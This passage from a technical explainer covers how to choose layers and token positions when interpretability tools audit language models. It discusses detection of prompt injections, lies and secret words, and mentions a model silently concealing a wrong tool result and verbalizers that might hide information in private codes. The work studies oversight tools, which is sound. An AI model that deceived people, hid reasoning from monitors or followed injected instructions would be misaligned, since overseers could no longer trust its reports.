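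Torrielli and colleagues then allowed descriptions for 5% of each transcript's tokens. They counted an audit as successful if at least one description was relevant, and divided the success rate by the rate from describing every token. In the last column, an audit needs three relevant descriptions to succeed.

| Dataset | Chat structure | Random choice | Chat structure, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
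| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret-word models | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The perfect score on Tensor Trust is almost no help in deciding how to choose tokens, because random choice did just as well. At least 68% of all tokens there give a relevant description. Even at 68%, three independent random picks would include a relevant one about 97% of the time.

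The judge's question is also poorly suited to Tensor Trust. The question is whether the model is following an instruction from the input, but the prompt itself tells the model to protect an access code. A description of the model obeying this instruction and resisting the attack can therefore count as relevant. Relevant descriptions were less common in transcripts where the attack succeeded than in the others.

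On Liars' Bench, selecting tokens by chat structure kept only 81.3% of the success rate. Only 1–2% of tokens there give a relevant description, and the evidence of a lie is spread across the conversation. Whether a reply is deceptive can depend on what the system prompt asked for, what the model said earlier and whether its answer fits with that, so no single token necessarily reflects all of it.

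A budget of 5% also allows only a few descriptions per transcript, because the transcripts are short. Their median lengths range from 74 to 264 tokens, so a typical transcript gets about four to thirteen descriptions. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would get 500, but Torrielli and colleagues didn't test transcripts of that length. They also tested only one layer of each model. The best tokens might be different at another layer, since information can appear at earlier tokens in one layer and reach the last token only in a later layer.

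### Relevant descriptions can still be wrong or redundant

The results depend on a single judge model, and Torrielli and colleagues note that testing its reliability would require a second judge and human reviewers. More importantly, the judge checks whether a description is about the threat, not whether it is true, so a description that invents a hidden instruction would also count as relevant.

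Many relevant descriptions also repeat what anyone could read in the transcript. The verbalizers were best at flagging injections that explicitly told the model to ignore its previous instructions. On Liars' Bench, about two thirds of the relevant descriptions for Llama-3.3-70B came from system messages that told the model to lie. Finding these tokens efficiently doesn't show that a verbalizer can find a lie that isn't evident from the text.

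The secret-word models are a better test, because the word appears in only 3 of 384 transcripts. But unlike a real auditor, the judge knew which word to look for. A single mention of "moon" among four descriptions might not stand out, so the stricter standard of three relevant descriptions is probably closer to what an auditor needs. By that standard, a 5% budget kept only 56.8% of the success rate.

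Repetition also helps us judge whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a verbalizer describe the last ten tokens of various texts, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. They checked only claims about the text itself, and neighbouring activations are similar enough that a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake. Still, the result is a reason to describe a few adjacent tokens instead of spacing all the descriptions as far apart as possible.

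Explaining adjacent tokens can also show when an idea first appears. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The description at the reported number referred to deception, but the descriptions at the tokens just before it didn't. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it wrote the number, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who read only the description at that number could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

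For a first look at a new transcript, Torrielli and colleagues suggest explaining the end of the input and the template tokens just before the reply. The activations there are available before the model writes anything, so an auditor could still stop a harmful reply. If there are many similar transcripts, it makes sense to describe every token in a few of them first. This shows how common relevant descriptions are and where they occur, so the auditor can tell whether choosing tokens carefully will improve on random choice.

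## How can a choice of layer and token be tested?

A researcher who tries enough layers and tokens will find a site where a probe or a verbalizer seems to work, even if the activations contain nothing relevant. A test has to rule out this kind of luck. It also has to show that an explanation came from the activation, and that the model uses what the activation contains. The following procedure covers all three:

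1. State the property and the earliest point in the text at which the model could have it.
2. Compare layers and positions on development examples.
3. Fix the site, along with every other setting, such as the pooling rule, the threshold and the verbalizer's prompt.
4. Test once on examples that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Compare the result with baselines that lack the activation or use the wrong one.
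6. Change the activation at the site and measure what happens to the output.

Once researchers state when a property can first arise, they can use earlier tokens as a control. Suppose the property is whether the model has noticed that a tool returned a wrong result. Causal masking prevents activations before the tool's output from reflecting this, so a probe should score at chance there. If it does better, something else in the prompt predicts the labels. For example, the faulty tool may appear mostly in longer conversations.

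Because texts differ in length, it makes sense to define token positions by their role instead of their number. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for natural language autoencoders. It uses the last token of the text for questions about the text, and the first token of the reply for questions about whether the model answers or refuses. It also gives each layer's exact index in Hugging Face's list of hidden states, which confirms that layer numbering for the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder starts at zero.

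### How good the best site looks by chance

Take the 32-layer model and the 200-token prompts from earlier. A researcher trains a probe at each of the 6,400 sites and tests all of them on the same 100 examples, half of which have the property. If the activations contain nothing about the property, each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

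or 5 percentage points. A single probe would reach 69% only about once in 11,000 tries. But the highest of 6,400 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best site would score about 69% by chance. Anyone who saw only that site's result would take it for a clear signal.

Real sites are not independent, because activations at neighbouring layers are similar. Probes at those layers tend to get the same examples right, which lowers the best score that chance produces. If the 6,400 sites behaved like 100 independent ones, the best chance score would average a little over 62%. The effective number is hard to know in advance, but a researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole sweep several hundred times with a new shuffle each time, and record the best score from each. The best score with the real labels should beat nearly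 all the best scores from the shuffled labels.

Testing the chosen site on held-out data is simpler. If the site has no real signal and scored best by luck, its expected accuracy on new examples is 50%, however strongly the sites correlate. A chosen site with a real signal also tends to score slightly lower on held-out data, because luck helps a site score highest in the sweep. The held-out score is therefore the one to report. A larger development set also reduces the effect of luck. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and the best of 6,400 independent sites would reach only about 56% by chance.

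The split should keep all tokens from one document on the same side, or a probe can score well by recognising the document. The held-out set is a valid test only once, because if a disappointing result leads the researcher to choose another layer or token position, those examples have become development data.

### Choices hidden in the scoring

A scoring rule can also involve selection. For Patchscopes, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of inserting the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counting a success if any output contains the answer. Each additional attempt makes an accidental match more likely, as it does when a verbalizer reads many layers.

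In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Patchscopes named an invented person's favourite board game 27% of the time. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA verbalizer, which gets one attempt per activation, named it 1% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that common board games are so few that a method with many attempts will often name the right one.

The choice of metric can also make a good site look bad. Bauer and colleagues found that activation oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUC was 0.83. The relative scores of "Yes" and "No" still separated the two classes, so a sweep based on accuracy could have rejected a useful layer.

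A single token may also be too little input for a fair test of a layer. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was given the full text and asked the same question.

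### Where a correct explanation might come from

A description may be correct on held-out examples even if it doesn't depend at all on the activation at the chosen site. Three controls help to check whether it does.

| Control | What changes | What a score that stays high suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | A model answers from the text, without an activation | The test doesn't require the activation |
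| Mismatched activation | The verbalizer receives an activation from another text | The answer comes from the question or from the verbalizer's habits |
| Different target model | The activation comes from a model that lacks the property, on the same text | The verbalizer supplies the answer itself |

As a control, Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with a plain model given the text but no activations. They used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and verbalizer, LatentQA and the plain model both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes had 0.38. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the plain model did better than both methods.

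They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from its layer-15 activations, then had the plain model answer from the reconstruction. The plain model's average accuracy over the six tasks was again 0.64. The verbalizer could therefore have succeeded by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. This result doesn't show that it did, but these tasks can't rule it out.

The text is also a strong baseline for explaining behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edits the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the system renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

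They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. In some runs, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions.

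The tools influenced individual predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This is a demanding test, because the activation at one token may not represent why the model behaves as it does. Each autoencoder also reads a single layer, so the result doesn't rule out that another layer would work better. But it does show that an explanation can sound relevant without adding any information beyond what is in the transcript.

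**Mismatched activations.** The simplest version of this control shuffles the activations among the examples, which should reduce the score to chance. A harder version uses an activation from a text that is nearly the same. Lek and colleagues pair texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and ask who lent the book. A judge model that can't see either text answers from the description. If y is the right answer, they measure

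separation = log [ p(y | matching description) / p(y | description of the other text) ]

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 with the matching description and 0.3 with the other, the separation is log 3, or about 1.1.

On three open models, the average separation was 0.6 to 1.1 after supervised training, and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 1.2 to 2.4. At 2.4, the right answer is about 11 times as probable with the matching description as with the mismatched one. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain details specific to the activation. But separation can also grow because the mismatched description becomes more misleading, so Lek and colleagues also compare each description with no description.

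To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, including a country of origin and a favourite food. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and used verbalizers that had never seen the biographies.

The LatentQA verbalizer identified the country 72% of the time when people's attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by their names. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned. When the attributes were invented, such as fictional countries, neither method ever answered correctly, although the target model had learned the facts.

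They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer, but not the target, had learned about the invented people. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the attributes from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may be guesses, because the training data had at most ten values per attribute, but none of them can have come from the target's knowledge.

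The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues gave a more encouraging result. On identical text, the verbalizer named the target model's own secret word far more often than another model's. This is plausibly because the secret words were ordinary ones like "moon", which appeared in the verbalizer's training data, whereas the names of fictional countries did not. Verbalizers may detect which familiar concept a target represents but be unable to report facts that were absent from their training. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different kinds of verbalizer.

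### Why reconstruction accuracy is a poor way to choose a layer

It is tempting to train natural language autoencoders at several layers and keep the one with the highest fraction of variance explained (FVE).

The autoencoder first trained on implausible statements shows why this is risky. In that experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions of text snippets for the supervised stage. After that stage, the autoencoder's FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that started from normal descriptions. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, raising the FVEs to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. But a judge found only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims about 1,000 new texts plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. The normal version's share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

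Some of the information probably came from the part of each description about the final token, which Claude tended to quote correctly even when it made up the rest. An autoencoder that started from only that part of the normal descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67, so the rest of a description may add little to the score.

Training removes text that carries no information. The experimenters gave every starting description an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and that sentence disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation in a way that the reconstructor can learn to use.

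Lek and colleagues measured the same problem on more models. One judge answers questions about the text from the description alone, as in the test with Alice and Bob. Another sees the text, splits the description into claims, and checks whether the text supports each one. For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but it invented three different names.

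The table compares the released autoencoders with versions that Lek and colleagues trained themselves using the same method, and with Flow-NLA, their alternative.

| Target model | Autoencoder | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims that the text doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| | Retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
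| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| | Retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

A description can evidently be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported, because a false detail may still point to the right topic. An unsupported claim may also be right about the activation, because the model may represent an idea that the text never mentions. Auditors often hope to find such ideas.

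A combined measure of unsupported claims and writing errors rose with the FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. This doesn't show that one causes the other, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

The usual loss may be part of the problem, because it depends only on an average. Suppose many activations could have produced a given description, and let μ be their mean. If activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest possible expected loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖. If four activations point up, down, left and right, a description that narrows them to left and right is informative. But both sets have mean zero, so the loss stays at 2 and training does not reward the verbalizer for the added information.

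Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description helps by ruling out "up". The method made fewer unsupported claims on all three models while remaining about as useful. However, the comparison relies on automated judges, and the reward doesn't require claims to be true.

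A verbalizer and a reconstructor might also develop a private code, using wording that carries information a human reader would miss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that models can pass the reconstruction test by using such codes, or by giving only the gist of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their autoencoders for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of a code. This check is easy to repeat for any new autoencoder.

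A better way to compare layers than the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is to ask a judge questions about the property of interest and measure how much its answers worsen when it is given mismatched descriptions. FVE is still useful for noticing that training has failed.

### Testing whether the model uses the site

An explanation that passes these controls may still describe something the model never uses. Activation patching can test this, and the score difference between two possible answers is a convenient measure of a patch's effect. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −4 in the Colosseum run and +4 in the Eiffel Tower run. A patch that raises the difference in the Colosseum run from −4 to +2 has produced 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the full change.

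The best site for reading a property is often a poor site for changing it. A property may still be easy to read at a late layer after the model has finished using it, in which case a patch there does nothing. A patch to the "Colosseum" token at an early layer can change the predicted city even though the city is not yet readable there, because later blocks retrieve the city from the patched name.

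It is therefore best to run separate sweeps for reading and for patching. Either sweep can select a site by chance, since some of 6,400 patches will change an answer by accident. The patching site also needs to be tested on new prompts, and its effect compared with that of a random change of the same size.

The attempt to change Claude's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" shows how much the type of intervention can matter. In the same description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If R(z) and R(z′) are the reconstructor's vectors for the original and edited descriptions, the edit gives a direction

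Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They tried two ways of using the edit, both only at the line break:

- **Steering** adds the direction to the original activation h, giving h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.
- **Direct patching** replaces h with R(z′), rescaled to the length of h.

Steering changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6 about half the time, while direct patching worked only in Haiku 3.5. At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But some outputs were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

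Steering may tolerate reconstruction errors better because it keeps the original activation. The reconstructor misses part of every activation, and direct patching discards that part. Steering uses the difference between R(z) and R(z′), so errors they share cancel out. A useful control would be to patch in R(z), the reconstruction from the unedited description. If this disrupted the couplet, the reconstruction would be at fault. If the couplet stayed the same with both R(z) and R(z′), the more likely explanation would be that the model doesn't rely on that site.

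Testing whether the choice of layer explains the difference between the two Claude models would require autoencoders at several layers of one model, with the same edit made at each layer.

The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so steering may have made that word more likely without changing a plan. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" in the experiment with odd and even numbers avoided this problem, because it didn't name a particular number to output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering with this edit worked better than steering with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public API.

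### Using the same site in another model

A site that works in one model may not work in another, so it needs to be tested again. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, using two techniques based on patching. Both techniques try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. For example, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, the vector should make the model name the capital of a new country without seeing the list.

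A task vector is the activation from a prompt with examples, used to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt without them. Researchers build a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads and add it to the residual stream. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer on eleven tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. They compared the best result with the model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations that reached each level.

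| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are probably optimistic. For function vectors, the search covered eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. The results use the highest score among these combinations, and each task had only 50 test examples. Even so, the vector recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only about half the cases.

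The best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a layer chosen for one model could easily work poorly in another. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking these differences to model features such as the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size.

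They found similar variation in DoLa, a method that compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to make answers more factual. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 0.26 to 0.32, but lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. The method assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers. But in several models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose at the same layer, so the earlier layers provided little useful contrast.

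Verbalizers also transfer poorly between model families. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama 3 activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact ranged from 0 to 0.20, while a Llama 3 verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. Verbalizers transfer much better between fine-tuned versions of one base model, as the tests on secret-word models showed.

For a model from a new family, it is sensible to start a sweep with the layer at the same relative depth and several layers on either side. Token positions may be easier to carry over, because a line break or the end of a question has the same role in any model. But chat templates differ, so the researcher should check which template tokens correspond before comparing results.
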